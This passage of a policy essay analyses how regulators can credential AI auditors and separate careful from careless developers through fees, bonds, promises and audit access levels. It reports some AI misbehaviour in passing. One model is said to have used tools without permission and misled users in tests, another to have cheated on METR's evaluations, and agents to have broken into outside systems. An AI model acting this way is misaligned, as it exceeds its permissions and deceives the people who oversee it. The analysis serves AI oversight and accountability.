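Developers in Illinois hire their own auditors, so they are the first to judge whether a firm is qualified, and they have an interest in approving an agreeable one. The Attorney General can penalise a developer for failing to obtain the required audit, and might argue that an audit by an unqualified firm doesn't count. The penalty would fall on the developer, and the auditor could still work for others.

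It is also uncertain how easily outsiders could check the developer's choice. A summary in the National Law Review describes a duty to publish a redacted audit report, while a second law-firm summary, also on Mondaq, describes publishing a summary of the report and giving the authorities a full copy on request.

Connecticut requires independent verification organisations (IVOs) to meet a standard and also limits their number to five. The IVOs will assess AI systems against the state's own risk standards, and companies whose systems pass can use the result as evidence in civil cases. The limit will exclude at least three good organisations if eight apply. If only two good ones apply, the state will do better to leave the other three places empty than to fill them with weaker applicants, though officials who want the pilot to succeed may find that hard.

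The FRONTIER AI Act would require very large developers to undergo an assessment by a licensed IVO every six months. If it covered the seven American developers that Brundage and colleagues name, they would together need 14 assessments a year. A separate federal draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, also relies on licensed IVOs, but would protect them from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. This protection might attract cautious firms to the market. It would also make lawsuits less of a deterrent to carelessness, so the threat of losing a licence would matter more.

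New York and Illinois both register AI developers and regulate what they do. The Paypers reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must use New York's new portal by 1 January 2027. A research centre at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review their safety frameworks, so developers are registered before their quality is assessed. Illinois will require developers to file their corporate identity, business locations, certain owners and regulatory contacts from the same date. The states can use these registers to identify whom to contact or fine, but the registers do little to distinguish careful developers from careless ones, because both can provide the required details.

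### ISO/IEC 42006 and AIUC-1

Professional bodies also screen auditors, and the credentials they issue may influence official ones. AB 1405 requires auditors to list any accreditations they hold, and SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing audit standards as far as practicable.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, describes what an AI management system should contain. Such a system is the set of policies, responsibilities and procedures by which a company controls its use or development of AI. Certification bodies audit companies against this standard. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, such as the competence of audit teams, to the general rules for certification bodies. An accreditation body can check whether a certification body meets ISO/IEC 42006.

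ISO/IEC 42006 is a useful check on whether an auditor can judge how a company is organised. With OpenAI's missed warnings, for example, such an auditor might ask who had the authority to stop a test and whether responders knew when to call that person. But a certificate for a management system doesn't show that a particular model is safe. An audit firm can meet the standard without employing anyone who could find a new way around a model's safeguards. A designation body that accepted the credential as proof of that skill would admit poor auditors who look well qualified.

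AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines standards and audits with insurance. Its accreditation of audit firms includes a witnessed audit, in which an assessor watches the applicant work. The assessor can see whether the team asks for the original logs, follows up vague answers and understands its own tests, which a written procedure would not reliably show.

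A firm that knows its audit is being witnessed will probably send its best people and take care. And unless the assessor already knows what is wrong with the system, nobody can count the flaws that the team missed. Suppose that 95 per cent of good firms and 75 per cent of poor ones would pass. A pass then raises the probability that a firm is good from 50 to only 56 per cent, about as much as one year without an incident in the first example of a developer's record. A failure is more informative, lowering the probability to 17 per cent.

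### What a credential leaves unknown

Kalkar and colleagues argue that an IVO cannot credibly certify its own evaluators, methods or designation, so someone else must certify them. Before an auditor starts work, an outsider can mainly verify what resources it has and what it has promised to do.

| Part of audit quality | What an agency can verify at entry | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
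| Competence | Qualifications, experience, written methods | What share of serious flaws the auditor finds |
| Effort | Planned staff and hours | Whether the auditor drops tests near a deadline |
| Integrity | Declared financial ties, rules on conflicts | Whether it reports a flaw that would delay a client's launch |

An auditor with experienced staff and a sound method is more likely to find flaws, but neither reveals its detection rate. Two firms could employ people with the same degrees and describe the same tests, yet one could find twice as many flaws because its staff are better at noticing odd behaviour. Kalkar and colleagues suggest proficiency tests for individual evaluators, modelled on those in forensic laboratories, which would measure this ability more directly.

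Agencies know even less about auditors' integrity. They can ask an auditor to disclose its investments and contracts, but these don't show whether it would soften a conclusion to stay on good terms with developers. CalMatters reports that Rif Saurous, who works at METR, described this "soft pressure" to a California Senate hearing. AB 1405 may help a little because it requires auditors to describe gaps in evidence and access. An auditor that gives a clean result after very limited access has to record that limit or break the law. However, the report goes to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

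Credentials also go out of date. Registered auditors in California have 90 days to report a change that materially affects their published information. If three of a firm's four specialists leave for a developer in March, customers may still be relying on the old description in May. A bill in Ohio would address a slower kind of decline by letting the state revoke an IVO's licence if its methods became obsolete.

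### How a good credential can weaken accountability

Even an accurate credential can weaken accountability once its holder has entered the market. *Candidate traits in elections*, a paper on voters and politicians, shows that a trait that makes a candidate more attractive can have this effect. Voters who already think highly of an incumbent may want to keep that person after a poor performance, so the incumbent has less reason to avoid one. A prestigious auditor could likewise keep its clients after a poor audit, and so have less reason to avoid one.

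Suppose a skilled auditor misses a serious flaw in 10 per cent of thorough audits and 40 per cent of careless ones. For an unskilled auditor, the figures are 40 and 70 per cent. As before, thorough work costs an extra $300,000 and renewal is worth $2 million. The regulator decides on renewal after one audit. The job ends after the second audit, so whoever does it has no reason to be thorough. The regulator therefore wants whichever auditor is more likely to be skilled, and a replacement has a 50 per cent chance of being skilled.

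An ordinary auditor also starts with a 50 per cent chance of being skilled. If the regulator expects thorough work, a missed flaw lowers that chance to 20 per cent, and the regulator replaces the auditor. Thorough work cuts the risk of dismissal by 30 percentage points, which is worth $600,000 to the auditor, so it does the work.

Now suppose that a prestigious credential raises the probability that an auditor is skilled to 90 per cent. After a missed flaw, that probability falls to 69 per cent if the regulator thinks the auditor was thorough, and to 84 per cent if the regulator thinks it was careless. Both figures are higher than the probability that a replacement is skilled, so the auditor keeps its designation either way. Because it gains nothing from thorough work, it skips that work and saves the $300,000.

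| | Ordinary auditor | Prestigious auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of skill at the start | 50% | 90% |
| Effort in first audit | Thorough | Careless |
| Chance of missing a serious flaw, first audit | 25% | 43% |
| Decision after a miss | Replace | Keep |
| Chance of missing a serious flaw, second audit | 53% | 43% |

In the first audit, the less prestigious auditor protects the public better because it is more careful. In the second, the prestigious auditor does better because it is more likely to be skilled, but this gain is smaller than the loss from its carelessness in the first. If renewal covered two audits instead of one, the gain would be slightly larger than the loss. A good credential can therefore do harm, but mainly when current effort matters a lot compared with future skill.

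A prestigious firm may have other reasons to be careful. DeAngelo argued that large auditors have more to lose from a failure because other clients may leave. In the example, a single failure never threatens renewal, so making renewal more valuable would not help. But clients can leave an auditor that the regulator has kept, if they hear about the failure and can hire another. Arthur Andersen was famous and had many clients to lose, but this did not prevent the scandal at Enron. In AI auditing, the clients are a few developers, some of whom might prefer a firm that misses problems.

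The prestigious auditor is protected because it is more likely to be skilled than its probable replacement. If the replacement also had a 90 per cent chance of being skilled, the regulator would want to dismiss the prestigious auditor after one missed flaw. A minimum licence that every auditor must hold therefore gives no auditor this protection, as long as licensed replacements are available. A rare designation above an open register creates a wider gap between its holders and their likely replacements. If California designates only two or three IVOs, they may be the firms it is later least willing to punish.

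### Expiring and narrow credentials

A credential that expires makes it harder for a firm to rely on an old reputation. Suppose again that each year there is a one-in-five chance that a firm's quality is redrawn from a pool in which half are good. After two years without new evidence, the prestigious auditor's chance of being skilled falls from 90 per cent to 76 per cent. If the regulator expects thorough work, one missed flaw now lowers that chance to 44 per cent, so the threat to replace the auditor is credible again.

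A regulator that reasoned this way would give an old credential less weight even if it had no expiry date. An expiry date still matters because officials may otherwise leave a famous firm alone. To suspend a designation under SB 813, they have to start a procedure and defend it, whereas a designation that expires will lapse unless the auditor earns a new one. The law neither sets a fixed term nor mentions renewal, so it is unclear whether the agency could add a term through its own criteria.

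Good auditors can renew an expiring credential, whereas the fixed terms discussed earlier force them out. But renewal has to require new evidence. If the agency checks the same qualifications and procedures each time, the same firms will pass however well they have audited. It could instead ask for a sample of recent audits, a list of flaws that came to light afterwards, and the names of the specialists who still work there. Frequent renewal takes staff away from auditing, and there are few auditors, so the agency might normally renew credentials every three years, and sooner if key staff leave.

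The other option is to limit what a credential covers. A firm might be qualified to test safeguards against cyberattacks but not to assess biological risks. The agency can examine a narrow skill more accurately, so it wrongly admits and wrongly rejects fewer firms. A firm that fails in one field also can't rely on its reputation in another. Kalkar and colleagues propose similar limits for audit findings.

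Narrow credentials also let a regulator bar an auditor from some work but not all, as it can a developer. In the water-utility case, the regulator could withdraw the auditor's approval for cybersecurity but still let it test models for deception. The drawback is that the regulator has fewer auditors to choose from in every field. If ten auditors each qualified in two of five risk areas, the average area would have four, and removing one would leave three.

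## Commitments and contract terms that separate good from poor types

An agency that can't check an auditor's diligence or honesty in advance can still learn from what the auditor is willing to give up. The economist Michael Spence analysed this idea in 1973, using education as his example. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course teaches nothing useful, as long as less able people find studying so hard that the degree isn't worth it. Economists call an action like earning the degree a costly signal.

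Let B be the benefit of being trusted. An action separates good types from poor ones if

cost to a good type < B < cost to a poor type.

Suppose a hospital group offers a $50 million contract to any developer that lets outside investigators read and report on all its past safety tests. A careful developer would spend $5 million on staff time. A careless one would spend the same and expect to lose another $70 million in business once the findings came out, so only the careful developer would accept. If the contract were worth $100 million, both would accept, and the hospital group couldn't tell them apart. A $40 million advertising campaign about safety wouldn't help the group tell them apart either, because it would cost both developers the same.

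In screening, the principal sets the terms and learns from who accepts them, whereas in signalling the agent chooses the action. *Contracts under Moral Hazard and Adverse Selection* (Guruganesh, Schneider and Wang, 2020) studies a principal that offers a menu of contracts and lets each type pick the one it prefers. For instance, a regulator could offer auditors either a flat fee of $1 million, or $700,000 plus a $500,000 bonus if a second team finds no serious flaw that the auditor missed. A skilled auditor that misses a flaw in 10 per cent of audits expects $1.15 million from the second contract, so it chooses that one. An unskilled auditor that misses a flaw in half of its audits expects only $950,000 from the second contract, so it chooses the flat fee.

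The regulator can then give the riskiest models to the auditors that chose the bonus. But it must leave some work for those on the flat fee, or unskilled auditors would choose the bonus contract too, since $950,000 is better than nothing. Guruganesh and colleagues also show that when type and effort are both hidden, a computer can't in general find a menu close to the best one in a reasonable time. A regulator would probably have to settle for simple terms that work fairly well.

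### Anthropic's promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic had a pledge of this kind in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could no longer keep up with its safety procedures. The third version of the policy dropped this pledge.

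A promise is an unusual signal because most of its cost comes later, and a company that breaks it may avoid much of that cost. Suppose a developer promises to pause under certain conditions, which have a 20 per cent chance of arising. Pausing would cost $2 billion, and breaking the promise would cost $500 million in lost trust. The expected cost of the promise is then $400 million for a developer that would keep it, but only $100 million for one that would break it. A signal that separates the two must cost the less trustworthy developer more, and this promise costs it less.

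A $5 billion penalty for breaking the promise would make both developers pause when the promise required it. The promise would then work as a sanction, but it would separate careful developers from careless ones only if careless developers expected to have to pause more often.

Anthropic lost some trust by withdrawing its pledge to pause. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi argues that other people had relied on the pledge, and that breaking it makes future agreements harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. He also gives Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it broke the promise. The announcement is some evidence of candour, because a developer that never intended to pause could have left the words in place and ignored them.

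Anthropic attributed the change to competition. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead." In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if only careful developers stop, the least careful will set the pace. A company that simply wanted the revenue would give the same reason as a responsible company that believed it.

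One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the company would support a rule that also bound its competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law requiring risk assessments, audits and limits on how fast AI systems may help build their successors. This fits the company's explanation, but a company risks little by proposing a law when nobody knows whether it will pass.

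Anthropic now publishes goals with target dates in place of the pledge. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goals it has completed or significantly changed. In February, for example, Anthropic aimed to build an internal method for getting around its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find at least as many weaknesses as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic reports that it finished in October, almost three months early. That is evidence of competence if the report is accurate, but Anthropic chose the goal, had "moderate confidence" of reaching it, and judged the result itself. A careless developer could also set goals it expected to meet.

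### How far companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023, 15 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on AI safety and security, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company runs a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies on each indicator, using what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 scores and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

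The average company met 53 per cent of the indicators.

| Company | Indicators met |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% |
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google | 77% |
| Microsoft | 73% |
| Amazon and Meta | 67% each |
| Average of the other ten | 41% |
| Apple (the lowest of those ten) | 13% |

The worst results were for protecting model weights, the numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. Eleven companies scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The study also gives an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 67.)

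Companies gave up almost nothing by signing, because the commitments carried no penalties and nobody monitored them. Companies that later published very little signed alongside those that published a lot, so signing hardly distinguished them. The scores are more informative but need careful interpretation. The companies had not promised to publish evidence, except under one commitment on public reporting, so a zero may mean that a company did the work without disclosing it, which could be sensible for security measures. Apple also had only five months between signing and the cut-off date.

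High scores can mislead too. Fourteen companies scored full marks on labelling AI-generated audio and images, but many did so because they made no models that generate either. Every company published its models' capabilities, which, as Wang and colleagues note, is also good marketing. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had agreements to share non-public information with the government, and only Google and Inflection had shown that they gave their trust and safety teams real authority or resources. A regulator would learn more about which companies are good types from these steps, because they are rarer and more demanding.

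Wang and colleagues recommend more precise promises, with a public report on each company's progress after, for example, six months. This would make a broken promise easier to notice, and so more damaging to a company that never intended to keep it.

### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

Pausing training sets a developer back more obviously than making a promise does. Axios reports that OpenAI paused some training after the attack on Hugging Face, in one case for two weeks. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such pauses as part of deliberately slowing development when safety work needs more time, and adds that the company's new requirements delay releases.

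By pausing, OpenAI lost time against its competitors. But its AI agents had just broken into another firm, and a careless company might well have paused in that position too. A second attack could have brought lawsuits or new laws, and the company would have needed time to repair its systems. The pause is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down without such pressure.

Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November 2026. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company put back the training of its next generation of models by at least six weeks and may extend the delay in January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. A CNN report, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), instead describes a pause in the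 general release of new advanced models. A company that holds back only the release loses sales but can still use the finished model in its own research, whereas delaying training postpones both the sales and the research use.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, which would make it more informative than OpenAI's pause. But Anthropic was also under pressure. It had gone public that month, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its offices on the day trading began. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. Nolan also mentions rumours that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. The company has not confirmed them, and some experts doubt them.

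Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement. If the delay caused this rise, delaying may have cost the shareholders nothing, and a careless developer would have had the same reason to announce a delay. The rise doesn't prove this, because investors may have been reacting to other parts of the announcement, or may have believed that the delay would prevent an expensive accident. Even if the shareholders gained, the company may have fallen behind its competitors.

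Public pressure can make a pause much weaker evidence that a developer is good. Suppose that 80 per cent of good developers and 10 per cent of poor ones would pause in a given situation. A pause then raises the probability that a developer is good from 50 to 89 per cent. If public pressure raises the share of poor developers who pause to 50 per cent, the probability rises only to 62 per cent.

Amodei wants developers to imitate one another in a "Race to the Top", in which responsible practices attract staff and customers, and competitors adopt the same practices to keep up. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. If this works, more developers will behave responsibly, but it will be harder to tell from their behaviour which of them would continue once the rewards disappeared. This is the pooling that Duggan and Martinelli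 found among politicians.

The transfer of more than 100 staff may be the stronger signal. A careless developer could announce a six-week delay that it needed anyway for technical reasons, but it would lose more by taking so many people off its main product for a year. Outsiders would need access to the company to confirm that the staff had changed jobs, and the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes could do this.

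### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026) reports that the company built it to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. In tests, it sometimes tried to use tools without permission and was more likely than earlier models to mislead users about what it had done. OpenAI decided not to release that version.

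The company lost the sales the new version would have brought, but not the whole cost of building it. Origo notes that OpenAI can train later models from the same base, and customers could still pay for GPT-6 Astra in the meantime. The company also had an ordinary commercial reason to cancel, because businesses don't want software that exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did.

A careless developer might also have been afraid to release the model. Mesazhi's *OpenAI anulon GPT-6.1 Astra për shkak të shqetësimeve të sigurisë* describes the pressure on OpenAI at the time and its apology for how it had handled its AI agents' intrusions into Australian government systems. But the failed tests were internal, so a careless developer could have released the model and kept the results to itself, and outsiders might not have discovered the problem for months. According to Mesazhi, the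 Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation before OpenAI confirmed it, so OpenAI probably didn't cancel the release just for the publicity, unless it was the newspaper's source. The cancelled release therefore seems better evidence of care than the pauses, though only for this model.

### An entry fee that unsafe developers refuse to pay

A regulator can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding what a company must sacrifice. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) studies a drug company that knows whether its drug works and a regulator that doesn't. The company must pay for a clinical trial before it can apply for approval, so it loses that money if the drug isn't approved.

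Suppose an AI developer likewise knows whether its model is safe. Approval is worth $100 million, and the regulator's test passes 5 per cent of unsafe models and 80 per cent of safe ones. Before any fee, applying is worth an average of $5 million to an unsafe developer and $80 million to a safe one. A non-refundable fee between those two amounts will therefore separate them, provided that both are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain. In general, the fee F and the value of approval V must satisfy

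P(pass | unsafe) × V < F < P(pass | safe) × V.

Unsafe developers do not apply, so every approved model is safe even though the test is sometimes wrong. If unsafe developers also applied and outnumbered safe ones by 20 to 1, 56 per cent of the approved models would be unsafe. The developer must pay the fee for each attempt. Otherwise an unsafe developer could keep retaking the test, and if the results were independent, it would have a more than 50 per cent chance of passing within 14 attempts.

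Now suppose approval is worth $40 billion, which is more realistic for a leading model. An unsafe developer would pay up to $2 billion for a 5 per cent chance of passing, so the fee must exceed $2 billion to deter it. If the regulator wants to charge only $5 million, it must cut the false-pass rate to 0.0125 per cent, or one in 8,000, so that an unsafe developer would only break even on average.

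Raising the pass mark that far would also fail most safe models. If scores are normally distributed, the share of safe models that pass would fall from 80 to about 12 per cent. To keep it at 80 per cent, the regulator would need about 3.3 times as many independent test cases. That may be much cheaper than a $2 billion fee, but thousands of slightly different versions of one question would not count as independent cases, and a test that the model can recognise and cheat on would not be enough either.

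Bates and colleagues apply the same calculation to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), using simplified versions of its rules and an assumed trial cost of $50 million. The table gives the average profit from submitting a placebo, a drug known to have no effect.

| Rule for approval | Chance that a placebo passes | If approval is worth $1 billion | $10 billion | $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
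| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| One trial, at a stricter standard | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

A rule that deters companies from bluffing about an ordinary drug can therefore fail for a very profitable one. An AI regulator that charged every developer the same fee and used the same test would have the most trouble deterring the companies with the largest markets.

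### Approval that grows with the evidence

Instead of raising the fee, a regulator can limit what a developer earns from passing. Bates and colleagues propose a licence that caps profit at an amount f(Z), where Z is the evidence from the trial. If C is the cost of applying, an applicant with an unsafe product can't expect to profit as long as

average of f(Z) for an unsafe product ≤ C.

Statisticians call the ratio f(Z)/C an e-value. It measures evidence against the claim that the product is unsafe, and its average is at most 1 if the product is in fact unsafe. Bates and colleagues prove that contracts of this kind give the best worst-case result for a regulator that has no idea how many applicants are unsafe.

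Suppose applying to release a model costs $5 million. A moderate test result allows a small release with profits of up to $20 million, and a strong result allows a larger one with profits of up to $200 million. If unsafe models get a moderate result 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 1 per cent of the time, their developers expect to earn up to $4 million, less than the cost of applying. If safe models get these results 30 and 50 per cent of the time, their developers expect up to $106 million. A later, wider release would need a new test and another fee. Otherwise, unsafe developers would apply in the hope of reaching it. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the theory to trials that change as results come in.

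Ramdas (2026), in *Truthful and Admissible Principal-Agent Testing with Nuisance Parameters*, asks whether a contract can also make developers honest about how good their product is. Some obvious designs fail. If the reward depends on a standard likelihood ratio, which compares how well the results fit the claimed improvement with how well they fit no improvement, every developer with a real improvement gains by exaggerating it. Ramdas constructs contracts in which developers earn the highest average reward by reporting the true improvement, even if they don't know how much the results will vary. However, he assumes that developers are risk-neutral and don't manipulate the data, and he considers manipulation "arguably impossible to handle". This is a serious limitation for AI, since GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests without anyone asking it to.

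The fee also matters because, without it, a better test can attract worse applicants. In *Ignorance Is Bliss* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a firm hires a manager and then gets an early signal of whether the manager's project will succeed. If the signal is precise, the firm will back even a weak manager's project when the signal is good, so weak managers apply. If it is noisy, the firm backs only able managers, so weak ones don't apply. Feng and colleagues find that slightly improving a poor signal can leave the firm worse off. Applying is free in their model, whereas in the fee example a more accurate test deters unsafe developers because they lose the fee when they fail.

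### Rules that developers can defeat by mixing models

*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) adapts this theory to AI. A provider pays an entry fee C and can earn at most R. If the regulator keeps the false-pass rate at or below C/R, providers that break the rules can't expect to profit. Singh and colleagues also ask when a regulator can achieve a "perfect market outcome", in which every provider that meets the requirement enters and every other provider stays out.

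They prove that this is possible only if the set of failing results is closed and convex. "Convex" means that any random mixture of two failing products must also fail, and "closed" is a technical condition about products exactly on the boundary. A checklist can easily break the convexity rule. Suppose a model must block at least 90 per cent of harmful requests about cyberattacks and at least 90 per cent of those about biological weapons. One model blocks 96 per cent of the first kind and 86 per cent of the second, and another does the reverse, so both fail. But a provider that sends each request to one of the two at random, with equal probability, blocks 91 per cent of each kind and passes without improving either model.

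A regulator that sees only the answers can't tell this mixture from a single model that blocks 91 per cent for each risk, so it must accept or reject them together. It could instead require an average of 90 per cent across the two risks, which satisfies the mathematical condition. But a provider could then offset weak protection against biological weapons with strong protection against cyberattacks, which may be worse than the loophole. A regulator that can inspect the provider's system could test each model separately.

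Singh and colleagues also tried their method on image classifiers that had to tell land birds from waterbirds. The rule penalised models that relied on the picture's background. With a fee of 15 and a maximum licence of 250, a model trained to avoid this shortcut reached the maximum, while an ordinary one did not recover its fee. The experiment shows that the calculation can work with real data, but scoring a bird classifier is much easier than scoring the safety of a frontier model.

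### Bonds, insurance and protection from lawsuits

A bond is a deposit held by the regulator that a developer loses only if its model causes harm, whereas a fee is lost either way. Suppose a developer must deposit $200 million for a year and forfeits it after a serious incident. With the incident rates used earlier, 10 per cent for good developers and 30 per cent for poor ones, the bond costs good developers an average of $20 million and poor ones $60 million. If permission to sell is worth $40 million, only good developers will post the bond. Unlike an entry fee, the bond also gives them a reason to stay careful afterwards.

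Bonds work badly for rare disasters because they have to be so large. If the yearly rates were 0.1 and 0.3 per cent, the bond would have to be between about $13 billion and $40 billion to have the same effect. A bond also gives developers another reason to hide incidents, so the regulator needs a way to discover them without the developer's help.

Insurance can spread such large losses, and a developer's choice of policy can reveal its type. Suppose an insurer takes $10 million off the premium if the developer agrees to pay the first $50 million of any loss. If the incident rate is 10 per cent for good developers and 30 per cent for poor ones, and losses always exceed $50 million, that promise costs a good developer an average of $5 million and a poor one $15 million. Only good developers therefore take the discount. However, a fully insured developer loses less from an accident and may become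 careless. And if a disaster costs more than the insurance and the developer's assets combined, the public bears the rest, so the premium won't reflect the full danger.

Legislators can also offer protection from lawsuits to developers that accept an audit, as the earlier version of California's SB 813 did. But if agreeing to an audit is enough to qualify, the protection attracts poor developers more than good ones, because poor developers are more likely to need it. If a good developer expects to pay $20 million in damages and a poor one $60 million, a law that halves these amounts is worth $10 million to the first and $30 million to the second. If developers must instead pass the audit, and 80 per cent of good ones and 5 per cent of poor ones would do so, the protection is worth an average of $8 million to a good developer and $1.5 million to a poor one. Only good developers would then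 gain by applying if the audit cost each applicant $4 million.

### Selecting for wealth and confidence

All these terms favour developers that can easily raise money. Suppose the $200 million bond costs an established company 4 per cent a year in lost returns, or $8 million, while a start-up has to borrow the money at 15 per cent and pays $30 million.

| Developer | Average loss from incidents | Cost of raising the money | Total |
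|---|---|---|---|
| Good, established | $20 million | $8 million | $28 million |
| Good, start-up | $20 million | $30 million | $50 million |
| Poor, established | $60 million | $8 million | $68 million |
| Poor, start-up | $60 million | $30 million | $90 million |

The bond now separates good from poor only when permission to sell is worth between $50 million and $68 million, a much narrower range than before. At $40 million the good start-up stays out, and at $70 million the poor established company enters. The regulator could help by setting bonds and fees in proportion to expected sales. In the earlier fee example, a developer whose approval is worth $100 million would pay a little over $5 million, while one whose approval is worth $40 billion would pay over $2 billion. But developers would have reason to understate their forecasts, so the regulator might have to collect part of the payment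 later from actual revenue, even from developers whose models it had rejected.

Fear of loss can also keep good developers out. Bates and colleagues point out that when applicants dislike risk, their contracts still deter unsafe ones but may also deter some safe ones. A small company might refuse to pay $60 million for an 80 per cent chance of earning $100 million if one failure would bankrupt it.

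The fee example also assumes that developers know whether their models are safe, when in practice they have only an opinion. A developer that thinks its model is safe with probability q will expect to pass with probability 0.05 + 0.75q. With a fee of $60 million and approval worth $100 million, it will apply if q is above 73 per cent. A cautious developer with a safe model will therefore stay out if it puts q at 70 per cent, while an overconfident one with an unsafe model will apply if it puts q at 95 per cent. A fee of $20 million would bring in every developer that puts q above 20 per cent, including many that have serious doubts about their own models.

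## Testing auditors and reviewing their work

Entry fees and conditional licences work only if the test behind them usually distinguishes safe models from unsafe ones, so they depend on the auditor who runs the test. It is hard for a regulator to judge that auditor by its reports, because in most audits nobody knows the correct answer. A clean report may mean that the model is safe, that the auditor is weak, or that the auditor had poor access.

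Suppose half of all audited models have a serious flaw. A competent auditor finds 80 per cent of these flaws and a poor one 40 per cent, and neither raises false alarms. The competent auditor will report no problem in 60 per cent of its audits and the poor one in 80 per cent. If an auditor is initially equally likely to be competent or poor, a clean report lowers the probability that it is competent from 50 to only 43 per cent. If one model in 20 has a flaw, a clean report lowers that probability to only 49.5 per cent.

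A reported flaw is stronger evidence, and in the first case it raises the probability to 67 per cent. But if the poor auditor also flags 40 per cent of sound models, both auditors report flaws in 40 per cent of their audits, and a regulator that counts findings can't tell them apart.

An auditor can also examine a model well but miss a flaw in the system around it. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews 58 works on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together. It argues that audits confined to the model miss failures that arise between components, and cites a finding that over 57 per cent of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3 per cent the full system. In the water-utility case, the safeguards might have held when the auditor tested the model alone but failed once someone connected it to other software.

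### What the auditor could have found

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Level | Typical time and access | What auditors can detect | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of the model, a few internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, glaring gaps in safety documents | Capabilities that need skilled prompting, practices that differ from the documents, any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
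| AAL-2, moderate | Months; a partial view of the model's internals, test logs, decision records, staff interviews | Negligence, selective use of favourable results, broken rules in the areas sampled | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to all models, authority to examine anything | Most concealment, major secret training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
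| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways of evading the checks | Several million dollars a year |

The costs are very uncertain. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought auditors could already reach AAL-1 and might reach AAL-2 by the middle of the year, but considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

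A regulator that investigates a failed audit should first find out which level the auditor was working at. Suppose the auditor in the water-utility case had three weeks and could only send queries to the model. If the criminals used an elaborate series of prompts, a good auditor at AAL-1 could easily have missed the weakness, so the failure is weak evidence that this auditor is bad. Suppose instead that the auditor spent months with the developer's test logs and didn't notice that the developer had reported only its best results. Auditors at AAL-2 should be able to notice this, so the failure is stronger evidence.

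More access helps with some tasks more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors, varying their size, the number of queries they could make and how much of a model's internals they could see. For two of the tasks, Goyal and colleagues scored an auditor by the probability that it would rate a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

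In one task, a developer sometimes reported the model's answer to a different question than the auditor had asked. Auditors that saw only the final answers scored about 0.5, however many queries they made, and improved only when they could see the model's raw scores or internal activity. In another task, auditors estimated how differently a model treated two groups of people. Extra queries and larger networks helped most, and access to the model's internals added little.

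The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Auditors that could see one internal layer scored 0.92 on average after training on 100 replies, while those that could see no internal layers scored 0.90 after 3,000. The first two tasks used small artificial models, so the exact figures may not apply to frontier systems. But the results suggest that a regulator can't make up for an auditor's poor access just by paying for more hours. Goyal and colleagues point out that even the investigators of the attack on Hugging Face could not query the main model involved.

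### Tests with known answers

In a proficiency test, the examiner knows what the auditor ought to find. Suppose an auditor receives ten models, each with one planted defect, and must find at least seven. If the auditor finds each defect with probability p, independently of the others, its chance of passing is

P(pass) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ (1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 7 to 10,

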